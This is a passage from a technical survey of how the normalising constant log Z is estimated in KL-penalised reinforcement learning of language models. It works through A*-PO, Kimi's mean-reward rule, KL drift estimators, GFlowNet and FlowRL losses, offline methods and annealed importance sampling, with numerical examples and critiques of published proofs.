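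Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this problem is general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, by which the estimate will very probably have passed the variance test. Their bound on this size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is mainly of theoretical interest. But they also ran the coin example with up to a million samples and compared the estimated standard deviation with the known error. The estimated standard deviation was unstable and often suggested convergence when there was none.

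They propose a different test, based on the largest weight in a sample divided by the sum of all the weights. If this share, averaged over repeated samples, is small, say below 0.01, no single response dominates. They prove that the share must be small once the estimator has converged, but a small share does not guarantee convergence. In their counterexample, half of the target's probability lies on one outcome that the sampling distribution almost never produces. The same problem arises when the reward is for a very rare correct answer. With p = 10^−6 and β = 0.05, the log-constant is 6.19. A thousand samples will almost always miss the correct answer, giving an estimate of 0, yet the average share is about 0.002, so the estimator passes the test.

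### A*-PO

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use the plain estimator in A*-PO, a method for training models to reason without the overhead of PPO or GRPO. PPO usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. GRPO has no critic, but it samples several responses per prompt during training and compares each reward with the group's average. A*-PO replaces both the critic and the group average with V* = β log Z, the soft value of the prompt, which depends only on the base model and can be estimated before training.

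The method has two stages:

1. For every training prompt, sample N responses from the base model and compute V̂ = β log Ẑ.
2. Repeatedly sample one response per prompt from the current policy q, and take gradient steps to reduce the square of β log[q(y|x)/π0(y|x)] − [r(x,y) − V̂(x)].

This is the QRPO loss with the raw reward in place of the quantile and an estimated constant in place of a known one.

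Brantley and colleagues prove that the average reward of the trained policies approaches that of the tilted policy as N and the number of training steps grow. They assume, among other conditions, that the base model's success rate is at least some v > 0 on every prompt. The part of their bound that comes from estimating the constant shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

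The proof has a gap when N is small. It bounds the error in V̂ by β/v times the error in the observed success rate, but this bound can fail if the sample contains no correct response. For p = v = 0.01, β = 0.1 and eight wrong responses, the bound would be 0.10, while the actual error is 0.54. The proof also gives a factor that is valid for every sample, β[exp(1/β) − 1], but it is about 2,200 at β = 0.1. A useful bound at small β therefore needs N well above 1/v. Brantley and colleagues illustrate the condition with v = 0.05, where 50 base-model responses have a more than 90% chance of including a correct one. With eight responses, the number used in their main experiments, there is a 66% chance that none is correct.

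### Two values of β

The experiments also depart from the algorithm in the theorem by using two values of β, which define very different constants. Brantley and colleagues estimate the constant with β = 1/2, to make the estimate smoother, but train with β = 0.001, so that the policy can optimise the reward more freely.

| Base success rate | Log-constant, β = 1/2 | V*, β = 1/2 | Log-constant, β = 0.001 | V*, β = 0.001 |
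|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.031 | 995.4 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.247 | 997.7 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.717 | 999.3 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 1.91 | 0.955 | 999.9 | 1.000 |

Even a perfect first-stage estimate would therefore differ from the constant of the training objective. For a prompt with a success rate of one half, the loss can be zero only if the policy raises the log-probability of a correct response by (1 − 0.717)/0.001 = 283 nats. No policy can do this, because correct responses already have half of the probability, so their log-probability can rise by at most log 2 = 0.69 nats on average.

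Training works anyway because the constant barely affects the direction of the update. In the gradient of the loss, V̂ multiplies the average gradient of log q over responses from q. That average is zero because the probabilities of q sum to one. Brantley and colleagues use this cancellation in a proof for a simple class of policies, but it holds for any policy with differentiable probabilities. As long as the responses come from the current policy, an error in V̂ changes the noise in the gradient but not its expected value. In the experiments, each batch of 256 prompts is used for two updates, so the responses are at most one update old and the cancellation is nearly exact.

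An ablation on N fits this explanation. Brantley and colleagues varied N from 1 to 32, using a 3-billion-parameter model and the MATH dataset of competition problems. As N grew, the regression loss fell and the training reward rose almost steadily, but accuracy on the MATH500 test levelled off at N = 8. They suggest that eight samples suffice because the trained models end up between the base model's pass@4 and pass@8. Their argument concerns which baseline is useful for training and provides little evidence of how accurately log Z is estimated.

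They also varied β in the first stage. As β tends to infinity, V̂ approaches the average reward of the sample, and as β tends to zero, V̂ approaches the highest reward. Results improved as β fell from infinity towards 1/8. They warn that even smaller values could set a target the model cannot reach.

Prompts on which all N responses are wrong can also be dropped before training. At N = 8, this cut training time by 28% and gave the highest accuracy of the runs compared. Dropping them would be a poor idea when measuring drift, because it removes many of the hard prompts, on which a strongly tilted policy drifts furthest.

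The table below shows the main results on MATH for three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each cell gives the accuracy on MATH500 in per cent, then the KL divergence from the base model.

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.8 / – | 50.8 / – | 62.8 / – |
| PPO | 57.0 / 0.151 | 65.8 / 0.111 | 74.4 / 0.133 |
| GRPO | 58.0 / 0.091 | 66.0 / 0.102 | 73.2 / 0.172 |
| REBEL | 57.8 / 0.098 | 67.0 / 0.099 | 74.6 / 0.124 |
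| A*-PO | 57.8 / 0.069 | 66.2 / 0.082 | 76.2 / 0.078 |

A*-PO had the lowest divergence at every model size and was about as accurate as the alternatives. It was also the fastest, taking 11.0 hours to train the 7B model, including the first stage, compared with 20.5 for PPO and 20.2 for GRPO.

A*-PO's low divergence is only weak evidence that the constant was estimated well. PPO and GRPO ran with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, a tenth of the value for A*-PO, and REBEL had no separate KL penalty, so the methods did not penalise drift equally. It is also unclear from the table whether the divergence is per token or per response, so it can't be compared with drifts in nats per response.

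### Kimi's rule

Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 are large language models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The training rule for both models omits the exponential average. Xu, Lu and colleagues analyse this rule and compare it with an update that estimates the constant in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026).

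The rule is a form of policy mirror descent, which trains in rounds. In each round, the ideal update tilts the latest policy πt instead of the original base model, so the normalising constant Zt belongs to that round only. A developer samples responses from πt and fits the new policy q by minimising the average square of

log[q(y)/πt(y)] − [λr(y) − log Zt].

Xu and colleagues call this version PMD-part, after the partition function. Kimi's version, PMD-mean, replaces log Zt with λ times the average reward under πt. In practice, the average reward is the mean over the other responses to the same prompt.

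The cumulant expansion shows what this leaves out. Expanding the log-constant around λ = 0 gives

log Z(λ) = λE[r] + (λ²/2)Var[r] + (λ³/6)κ3 + …,

where the averages are over the policy that is being tilted and κ3 is the third central moment of the reward. Kimi's rule keeps only the first term. In the three-response example at λ = 1, the first term is 0.705, the first two add up to 0.898, and the true value is 0.916. For the hard prompt with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is only 0.10 out of 5.40. Adding more terms would not fix this, because for p = 0.01 the series diverges once λ exceeds about 5.6.

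The omitted remainder, log Z − λE[r], is the centred log-constant KL(π0‖πλ) with πt in place of π0, and Kimi's rule in effect sets it to zero. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that an exact update raises the average reward by at least the centred log-constant divided by the step size, which is λ here. In the three-response example at λ = 1, this lower bound is 0.211 and the actual gain is 0.432.

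### What the mean-reward rule optimises

With a wrong constant, the targets no longer define a probability distribution. The exponentials of λ times the centred reward average more than 1 under πt, so a policy that hit every target would have probabilities that sum to more than one. The fitted policy has to compromise, and Xu and colleagues work out how. Let Δ(y) be the reward minus its average under πt. Minimising the loss with a Lagrange multiplier c for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one gives

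log[q(y)/πt(y)] = λΔ(y) − cλ²·q(y)/πt(y).

The exact update subtracts the same number from every response's log-ratio. Here the subtraction is proportional to the ratio itself, so it mostly holds back the responses whose probability grows most. Solving for q requires the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·exp(w):

q(y) = πt(y)·exp{λΔ(y) − W[cλ² exp(λΔ(y))]}.

For the hard prompt, solving these equations numerically gives a success rate of 26% after one ideal round of PMD-mean, up from 1%. The exact update would raise it to 99.55%. The drift from πt is 0.63 nats, compared with 4.56 under the exact update. Since the reward has only two values, the new policy is still a tilted policy, but its tilt strength is 3.55 instead of the nominal 10.

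Xu and colleagues also show that PMD-mean solves a recognisable optimisation problem exactly. It maximises

E_q[r] − β KL(q‖πt) − (c/2β) χ²(q‖πt).

The third term is an additional penalty on large changes in probability, and its weight depends on the rewards. With a right-or-wrong reward and a small β, c/β is close to p(1−p), where p is the current success rate, so the penalty remains even as β tends to zero.

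In that limit, raising the success rate from p to μ adds a penalty of about (μ − p)²/2. When μ is close to 1, the penalty cancels all but a fraction p of the benefit of a further gain. This explains a comparison that Xu and colleagues derive for small β. PMD-mean multiplies the probability of a wrong response by about exp(−p/β), whereas the exact update multiplies it by about exp(−1/β)/p. PMD-mean therefore suppresses wrong responses least strongly early in training, when success is rare.

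### Limited samples and the experiments

The caution helps when a developer has only a few responses per prompt. Suppose that one of 16 responses is correct and β = 0.05. PMD-part estimates the constant for each response from the other 15. For the correct response, the other 15 are all wrong, so the estimated log-constant is 0. For each wrong response, the other 15 include the correct one, so the estimate is 20 − log 15 = 17.3. PMD-part's target therefore lowers the log-probability of every wrong response by 17.3 nats, while PMD-mean's target lowers it by only 1.3. Both targets raise the log-probability of the correct response by 20 nats, far more than any policy could achieve on average unless success were extremely rare.

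Xu and colleagues find that PMD-part's error behaves differently below and above about 1/p samples, consistent with the sample-size condition for the plain estimator. In simulations with β = 0.05 and success rates between 0.01 and 0.2, PMD-part's targets were much less accurate than PMD-mean's when success was rare and samples were few. With many samples, PMD-part can be more accurate, because its error disappears while PMD-mean's raw targets keep a systematic error.

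They then trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and a reward of +1 or −1. They used each batch of responses for 16 consecutive updates. Xu and colleagues explain that large batches make generating responses, the main bottleneck in this kind of training, more efficient. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and averaged the results of 32 attempts per problem.

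| Model and method | β | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | – | 17.08 | 10.52 | 13.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fresh responses for every update | – | 18.65 | 18.33 | 18.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PMD-mean | 0.005 | 19.69 | 19.48 | 19.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PMD-mean | 0.01 | 17.60 | 17.50 | 17.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PMD-mean | 0.02 | 22.50 | 16.67 | 19.58 |
| Qwen3-30B, GRPO | – | 36.56 | 27.92 | 32.24 |
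| Qwen3-30B, PMD-mean | 0.01 | 50.00 | 35.10 | 42.55 |
| Qwen3-30B, PMD-mean | 0.1 | 50.83 | 37.19 | 44.01 |

PMD-mean clearly beat GRPO in this setting, where most updates used old responses. Its advantage on the 7B model was at most about one point over a policy-gradient method that generated fresh responses for every update. Scores vary by two points across values of β, with no consistent trend, so this advantage may be noise. The gain in speed is clearer. PMD-mean took 0.0126 milliseconds per token, and the method with fresh responses took 0.0569. On the 30B model, PMD-mean scored about the same as GSPO, a newer variant of GRPO (44.01 against 43.96).

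PMD-part was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β. The cause may be the noisy estimate of the constant, the very aggressive update that would remain even with a perfect constant, or both. The training runs do not separate these causes. A run with several hundred responses per prompt would reduce the noise but not remove the aggressive update.

In the A*-PO ablation, the average reward did worse than an exponential average with a moderate β, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But A*-PO trained on nearly fresh responses, for which an error in the constant mostly cancels, and it never computed the constant at a β below 1/8. With 16 updates per batch, the error cancels this way only in the first update, and after that the choice of constant changes the result of training.

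### A wrong constant in training and in measurement

Training can benefit from an incorrect normalising constant. In A*-PO, a smooth but incorrect value serves as a baseline, and in Kimi's rule the error adds a penalty that stabilises training. Developers judge both methods by the accuracy of the resulting model, and can tune β until that accuracy is satisfactory. Tuning β this way cannot compensate for an error in log Z when measuring drift, because the error passes directly into the result.

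For the hard prompt with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the drift of the tilted policy is 9.955 − log Z, which is 4.56 nats with the correct constant. Using Kimi's value of 0.10 for log Z gives 9.86 nats, more than twice the correct figure and well above the ceiling of 4.61. This equals the sum of the divergences in both directions, 4.56 + 5.30, because Kimi's value is below log Z by exactly the second divergence. Eight base-model samples usually give log Ẑ = 0, which makes the estimated drift 9.96 nats.

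The same error affects the estimated distance from a trained policy to the ideal one. Suppose a trained policy succeeds half the time and has the minimum drift for that success rate, 1.61 nats. By the any-policy identity, its divergence from the tilted policy is 5.40 − 5 + 1.61 = 2.01 nats. With the usual eight-sample estimate of 0 in place of 5.40, the formula gives −3.39, which reveals the error because a divergence cannot be negative. If the policy had instead drifted by 7 nats, the same estimate would give a plausible 2.0 nats, when the correct value is 7.4.

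## Estimating the constant from the trained model

Once training has produced a policy q, a developer can sample from it as easily as from the base model and use the samples to measure the drift of q without any normalising constant. If q is close to the tilted policy, these samples also give a much better estimate of log Z than base-model samples do. However, they don't include responses that q has stopped producing, so a wrong estimate can appear to have no error.

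### Measuring drift directly

The plain estimator of drift averages the log-ratio log[q(y)/π0(y)] over M responses sampled from q, and needs neither the reward nor Z. It is correct on average, and its variance is the variance of a single log-ratio, divided by M.

A single log-ratio can be negative even though drift cannot. In the earlier three-response example, the trained policy q is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and the base model is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so the log-ratios are 1.099 for A, −1.099 for B and −0.511 for C. Their average under q is the drift, 0.396 nats, but an estimate from one response is negative 40% of the time.

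Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, examine a popular correction that John Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds π0(y)/q(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. This term averages zero under q, provided that q can produce every response that the base model can, and the corrected value is never negative because log u ≤ u − 1. In the example, the values for A, B and C become 0.432, 0.901 and 0.156, and the standard deviation of a one-response estimate falls from 0.88 to 0.21. But the correction becomes very noisy when q rarely produces a response that the base model often produces. If q gave B a probability of 0.0001, a single B in the sample would contribute almost 3,000 nats.

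Amini and colleagues propose a different estimator, which uses a standard statistical technique called Rao–Blackwellisation. The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, and each term depends on which token the policy happened to sample. Given the text so far, one can average that term exactly over the whole vocabulary, because both models output a probability for every possible next token. The estimator therefore replaces each sampled term with the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions:

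Σ_t Σ_v q(v|y_<t) log[ q(v|y_<t) / π0(v|y_<t) ].

Here y_<t is the response before position t, and v runs over the vocabulary. The preceding text still has to be sampled. The replacement leaves the average unchanged, and the result is never negative because each term is a divergence. It adds little computation, since the models compute these next-token probabilities anyway.

To test the estimators, Amini and colleagues started from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it with DPO to write positive ones. They used a sentiment classifier to pick the preferred response in each training pair. They took 512 prompts of two to eight tokens from held-out reviews, sampled 4,000 responses to each, and computed every estimator repeatedly from small groups of responses. The table gives the mean estimate of the drift in nats and its standard deviation.

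| Estimator | 1 response | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's correction | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The Rao–Blackwellised estimator roughly halved the variance, about the same reduction as doubling the number of responses would give. If the standard deviations refer to averages over the 512 prompts, as seems likely, the plain estimate for one prompt from one response has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats. Measuring drift on individual prompts would then require many more responses than measuring the average.

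Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean of Schulman's correction to numerical instability, but ordinary sampling error could also contribute. The average of π0(y)/q(y) over responses sampled from q is an importance-sampling estimate of 1, and it is usually too low when the sample misses rare responses with very large ratios.

They also state a theorem that the Rao–Blackwellised estimator never has a higher variance than the plain one, but this is false for some pairs of models. Suppose the base model writes "a" and stops with probability 0.25, and otherwise writes "b", which it follows with "c" one time in three. The responses "a" and "bc" then each have a base probability of 0.25. If q produces each of them half the time, both log-ratios equal log 2 = 0.693, so the plain estimator is exact from a single response. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator gives 0.144 for "a" and 1.242 for "bc",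 because it removes the noise at the first token, which in the plain estimator exactly offsets the difference in drift at the second.

This exception matters for right-or-wrong rewards. Under a strong tilt, the tilted policy is almost the base model restricted to correct responses, so nearly all its log-ratios are close to log(1/p), where p is the base model's success rate. The plain estimator is then hard to improve on. A developer can compute both estimators from the same responses and compare their spread.

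Better estimates of drift also helped in training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each estimator, using values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and looked for models that no other model beat on both reward and drift. Training with the Rao–Blackwellised gradient produced 76% of these models, and 95% of those with a drift below 5 nats.

### The log-constant from the same samples

Subtracting the log-ratio from λ times the reward gives a quantity from which several estimates of log Z follow. Define

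ℓ(y) = λr(y) − log[q(y)/π0(y)].

Substituting the definition of the tilted policy turns this into

ℓ(y) = log Z(λ) − log[q(y)/πλ(y)].

If q is exactly the tilted policy, the last term is zero and ℓ(y) equals log Z for every response, so one sample would be enough to compute log Z.

For any other policy, the average of ℓ under q is log Z − KL(q‖πλ). This average is the lower bound on log Z from the Bayesian interpretation of training, and the gap between it and log Z is the distance from the trained policy to the ideal one. For the trained policy in the three-response example, ℓ is 0.693 for A, 1.099 for B and 1.204 for C. The average of these values under q is 0.887, the bound calculated earlier.

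Averaging exp(ℓ) instead removes the gap. Since exp(ℓ(y)) = Z·πλ(y)/q(y), its average under q is Z, as long as q can produce every response that the tilted policy can. This is importance sampling from the trained model instead of the base model. In the example, exp(ℓ) is 2, 3 and 3.33, and its average under q is 2.5, the true value of Z. The relative variance with N samples is 0.061/N, compared with 0.52/N for base-model samples, so the same accuracy takes about one eighth as many responses. The variance is zero exactly when q is the tilted policy. For any other q, the logarithm of the average is still too low in expectation, as it is with base-model samples.

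The advantage can be much larger on hard prompts. For the earlier prompt with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, eight base-model responses usually give an estimate of 0 instead of 5.40. If training has raised the success rate to one half without changing the relative probabilities of the correct responses or of the wrong ones, ℓ is 6.09 for a correct response and 0.68 for a wrong one. The average of ℓ is 3.39, which is 2.01 nats too low, but the logarithm of the average of exp(ℓ) over eight responses has a standard error of about 0.35 nats. The chance that none of the eight is correct is 1 in 256.

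By the sampling law of Chatterjee and Diaconis, sampling from the trained model q requires about exp(KL(πλ‖q)) responses, instead of the exp(KL(πλ‖π0)) required when sampling from the base model. If the tilted policy is 20 nats from the base model but only 3 nats from the trained one, the number of responses needed falls from roughly half a billion to about 20, up to a factor that depends on the spread of the importance weights.

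If q is close to the tilted policy, KL(q‖πλ) is about half the variance of ℓ. In the three-response example, this gives 0.0286 for a true gap of 0.0293. A developer who sees nearly constant values of ℓ can safely conclude that q has reached the tilted policy only if q still produces every kind of response that matters.

### When training has dropped a good kind of response

Suppose a mathematics problem has two valid solutions, one by geometry and one by algebra. The base model finds the geometric solution 3% of the time and the algebraic one 1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Correct responses earn a reward of 1, and β = 0.1. After training, the model never produces the geometric solution, but its ratio of algebraic solutions to wrong answers is the same as the tilted policy's.

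| | Geometry | Algebra | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Tilted policy | 0.749 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| Trained policy | 0 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| ℓ | never sampled | 5.40 | 5.40 |

Every response from the trained policy has the same ℓ, so the variance is zero, the importance weights are all equal, and the average of ℓ equals the logarithm of the average of exp(ℓ). The policy also succeeds 99.6% of the time. But the true constant is 0.96 + 0.04·exp(10) = 882, so log Z is 6.78, and the estimate of 5.40 is 1.38 nats too low. In general, if q equals the tilted policy restricted to some set of responses, the estimate is too low by −log s, where s is the probability of that set under the tilted policy. Here s is 0.251.

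The error hides the surplus drift that the measure should reveal. The trained policy has drifted 4.56 nats from the base model, but 3.18 nats would be enough for its success rate, so 1.38 nats are surplus. Putting the wrong constant into the any-policy identity gives KL(q‖πλ) = 5.40 − 9.96 + 4.56 = 0, which would make the trained policy appear ideal, with no surplus drift.

Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability causes nearly the same problem. If the trained policy still wrote the geometric solution once in a million attempts, the average of exp(ℓ) would be correct in expectation, but a thousand samples would miss that solution 99.9% of the time and show the same constant ℓ.

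In this case, sampling from the base model reveals the problem. A thousand samples would contain about 40 correct responses and give an estimate of 6.78 for log Z, with a standard error of about 0.15. When the base model almost never succeeds, this check also fails, and samples from the base and trained models can miss the same responses.

Such collapses are a known risk of KL-penalised training. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, point out that minimising KL(q‖πλ) can make a policy settle on a few kinds of response. The incentive against this is weak in the example, where a policy that drops geometry loses 1.38 nats, or only 0.138 of reward at β = 0.1.

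### Learning the constant during training

Some training methods treat log Z as something to learn together with the policy. Many of them come from work on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to sample objects with probability proportional to a given weight. For KL-penalised training, the weight of a response is π0(y)·exp(λr(y)), and the weights add up to Z. A common loss, called trajectory balance, is

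( log Zφ(x) + log[q(y|x)/π0(y|x)] − λr(x,y) )²,

where Zφ is a learned estimate of the constant for prompt x. This is simply the square of log Zφ(x) − ℓ(y). If the loss is zero for every possible response, q is the tilted policy and Zφ is the true constant.

Before that point, the learned value generally differs from log Z. For a fixed policy, the mean of ℓ minimises the average squared error, so a network that fits this loss perfectly on the policy's own responses outputs that mean, which is the lower bound log Z − KL(q‖πλ). In the geometry example, the loss is zero for every response the policy produces, but the learned log-constant is 5.40 instead of 6.78.

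Bartoldson and colleagues use the average of ℓ over a batch of responses to the same prompt instead of the network. Minimising the loss then means making ℓ equal across the batch. Their system generates responses on some processors while another trains on a shared buffer of past responses, which makes training at least four times faster. The buffer can also keep kinds of response that the current policy no longer produces.

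The average of ℓ is a lower bound on log Z only if the responses come from q itself. For old responses from some other policy μ, the average is log Z + KL(μ‖q) − KL(μ‖πλ), which can lie above or below log Z. In the three-response example, averaging ℓ over base-model responses gives 1.070, which is more than the true log Z of 0.916.

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, used a GFlowNet loss with no separate constant. It suits tasks in which a text could stop after any token. Let R(y_≤i) be the weight of stopping after the first i tokens. The loss adds up, over all pairs i < j, the square of

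log { R(y_≤i)·q(y_i+1…y_j | y_≤i)·q(stop | y_≤j) / [ R(y_≤j)·q(stop | y_≤i) ] }.

When all these terms are zero, R(y_≤i)/q(stop | y_≤i) equals the total weight of every text that begins with those i tokens. When i = 0, this total is the normalising constant, so the trained policy still provides a way to calculate it. Hu and colleagues combined samples from the current policy with samples at other temperatures and stored texts from earlier in training to help training find responses that the policy would miss.

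### FlowRL and the random constant

FlowRL applies trajectory balance to long chains of reasoning. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, compute log Zφ with a small three-layer network that reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt. Their loss is

w·( log Zφ(x) + (1/|y|) log[q(y|x)/π0(y|x)] − λr̂(x,y) )²,

where |y| is the number of tokens and w is a clipped importance weight that corrects for slightly old responses. The tilt strength λ is 15. The normalised reward r̂ is the raw reward minus the average of a group of eight responses, divided by the group's standard deviation.

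FlowRL raised the average accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six mathematics benchmarks to 48.4%, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. A GPT-based judge also rated its solutions as more diverse. Zhu and colleagues present these results as evidence for matching a whole distribution instead of maximising reward. They do not compare the learned constant with a known value in their main experiments.

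There are two good reasons to doubt that the network's output is close to log Z. First, normalisation makes the rewards in every group average zero, so on fresh responses the output that minimises the loss is minus the average log-ratio per token. This is the negative of the drift per token, and it contains no reward term. Second, the normalised reward changes as the policy improves, so the target has no fixed normalising constant.

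Dividing by length changes the target further. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows for a similar loss that if every response has L tokens, the ideal policy has a tilt strength of Lλ instead of λ. If lengths vary, the target also depends on length in a way that no single normalising constant can describe.

Liu and colleagues tested the network's contribution by replacing its output with random numbers. They drew these from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to resemble the network's outputs. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 36.19% with the random numbers and 35.63% with the network. They conclude that the learned constant contributes almost nothing to accuracy, and blame it for the very large gradients in FlowRL's training logs.

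This result is less surprising given the scale of the reward terms. With λ = 15, they have a standard deviation of 15 within a group, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 is comparatively small. As in A*-PO, an error in the constant also mostly cancels when the responses are fresh and similar in length. The experiment is strong evidence that FlowRL can train well without the correct value of log Z, but it does not show that a constant could never affect training.

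Liu and colleagues instead propose GFlowRL, which uses the average of ℓ over the current group and limits large errors in the loss. It averaged 40.92% accuracy on the same benchmarks. Without the limit, accuracy was 37.02%, less than one point above FlowRL with random numbers. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the limit rather than a better constant, although the methods also differ in other settings.

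Liu and colleagues prove that the average of ℓ equals log Z when the loss is zero and the policy has stopped changing. The proof assumes that the zero-loss condition holds for every response with positive weight. This matters in practice because, as in the geometry example, a sample can satisfy the condition perfectly while most of the tilted policy's probability lies elsewhere. As printed, their estimate uses the log-ratio of the whole response, while the loss divides that ratio by length, so the estimate and the loss correspond to different tilt strengths.

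### Constants from logged responses

Developers often have a fixed collection of prompts, responses and ratings, and would like to train on it without generating anything new. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, introduce Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) for this purpose. One version trains a second network V alongside the policy and minimises the average of

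½( r(x,y) − V(x) − β log[q(y|x)/π0(y|x)] )²

over the logged responses. The ideal value is V* = β log Z, so apart from a constant factor this is trajectory balance again.

Richemond and colleagues prove that the tilted policy and V* are the only solution if the policy that generated the data can produce exactly the same set of responses as the base model. This is again because only one constant makes the probabilities sum to one.

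A finite dataset does not meet this condition. If the dataset contains only one response y1 to a prompt, any V(x) of at least r + β log π0(y1|x) allows a loss of zero, because q can put the remaining probability on responses outside the dataset. For a response with a log-probability of −100, a reward of 0 and β = 1, any value above −100 allows this. The network's output then depends on how it generalises from other prompts, and a low loss does not show that it has learned log Z.

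An error in V also matters more here than in A*-PO. Richemond and colleagues bound the resulting error in the log-probability of any response by

(2/β)·max_y |(V^q(x) − V(x))·(1 − q(y|x)/μ(y|x))|,

where μ is the policy that generated the data and V^q is the best value for the policy q that results from training with V. The bound is zero if q and μ are the same, and can be large if they differ. They report that DRO clearly outperformed KTO, another method for individually rated responses, using T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. That comparison concerns the trained policies, and leaves open how accurate V was.

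Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, replace the value network with a direct calculation. Their method, RPO, regresses log[q(y)/π0(y)] on r(y)/β − log Ẑ with a squared loss, where

Ẑ(x) = Σ_j π0(y_j|x)·exp(r(x,y_j)/β)

and the sum runs over the logged responses to the prompt. It resembles the definition of Z, but the definition covers all possible responses, while a log contains only a few. If the logged responses came from the base model, the correct estimate would be the plain average of exp(r/β), without the factor π0.

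The difference is large for long texts. Four logged responses with log-probabilities of −100 and rewards of 0 give log Ẑ = −98.6, whereas the plain average gives 0. With the first estimate, the regression target puts all of the policy's probability on those four responses. With only one logged response, the reward cancels, and the target probability is one however bad the response is.

Faye and colleagues nevertheless report that RPO gave better responses than DRO and KTO and limited the policy's divergence from the base model. The limited divergence is hard to reconcile with the formula, since a policy that met such targets would have drifted by about 99 nats. Training may have stopped far short of the target, or the code may normalise differently from the formula.

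Their ablations leave it unclear how much the constant matters. Removing it lowered the win rate against a supervised baseline, as judged by GPT-4o, by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points across six models. Compared with using every response per prompt, keeping only 25% also lowered the win rate, but keeping 75% raised it on all six models. On FlanT5-XL, for instance, the win rate was 83.4% with 25% of the responses, 89.3% with 75% and 86.2% with all of them. These experiments measure the quality of the generated text, and judging the estimate itself would require comparing Ẑ with a known constant.

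### Checking against a known target

A network can also learn Z directly from its definition. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes the general method of training a network with squared error to predict a quantity from single samples, so that it learns the quantity's average for each input. Applied to exp(λr) for base-model responses, this would give Z(x) and could share information between similar prompts. But for the hard prompt with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the training value is 1 for 99% of the samples and about 22,000 for the rest, so the network's estimate would depend on rare successes, as the plain estimator's does.

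Hu and colleagues ran the clearest test against a known answer. They asked a 6-billion-parameter model for a random integer between 0 and 100. The KL divergence from its distribution to the uniform one was 3.37 nats before GFlowNet training and 0.0000975 afterwards. If each of the 101 integers has a weight of one, the log-constant is log 101 = 4.615, and the average of log-weight minus log-probability under the trained model would underestimate it by 0.0000975. PPO training made the model produce valid numbers but left their distribution heavily skewed. The test shows that a language model can match a target almost perfectly when there are only 101 possible outcomes.

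Liu and colleagues used a harder artificial target, a mixture of three normal distributions in 100 dimensions. FlowRL and the version with random constants both produced nearly uniform samples that missed the three peaks. Real language tasks have no such target for comparison. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists the evaluation of GFlowNets as an open problem: "we don't know how to efficiently evaluate goodness-of-fit", because sampling from the optimum is difficult.

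When exact samples from the tilted policy are available, the average of ℓ over them is log Z + KL(πλ‖q), an upper bound that can be compared with the lower bound. In the geometry example, about three quarters of those samples would be geometric solutions. The trained policy assigns them zero probability, so the upper bound would be infinite and the missing solutions would be obvious.

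## Annealed importance sampling and the rate–distortion experiment

When sampling from the base model, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the distance between that model and the tilted policy. Sampling from the trained model shortens this distance only if training went well. Annealing needs no trained policy. It moves from the base model to the tilted policy in small steps, through a series of tilted policies that each favour reward slightly more than the last.

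Choose tilt strengths 0 = λ0 < λ1 < … < λK = λ, and write δk for the step from λk to λk+1. Since Z(0) = 1, multiplying the ratios between neighbouring constants gives Z(λ). Each ratio is an average over the weaker of the two neighbouring policies:

Z(λk + δk)/Z(λk) = Σ_y π0(y) exp(λk·r(y)) exp(δk·r(y)) / Z(λk) = E_πλk[exp(δk·r)].

Suppose the rewards of base-model responses to a prompt follow a standard normal distribution. Then Z(λ) = exp(λ²/2), so the log-constant is λ²/2. Under the tilted policy, the reward is still normal with standard deviation 1, but its mean is λ. The drift is therefore λ·λ − λ²/2 = λ²/2. At λ = 6, both the log-constant and the drift are 18 nats. By the sampling law of Chatterjee and Diaconis, plain sampling needs on the order of exp(18) responses, or about 66 million.

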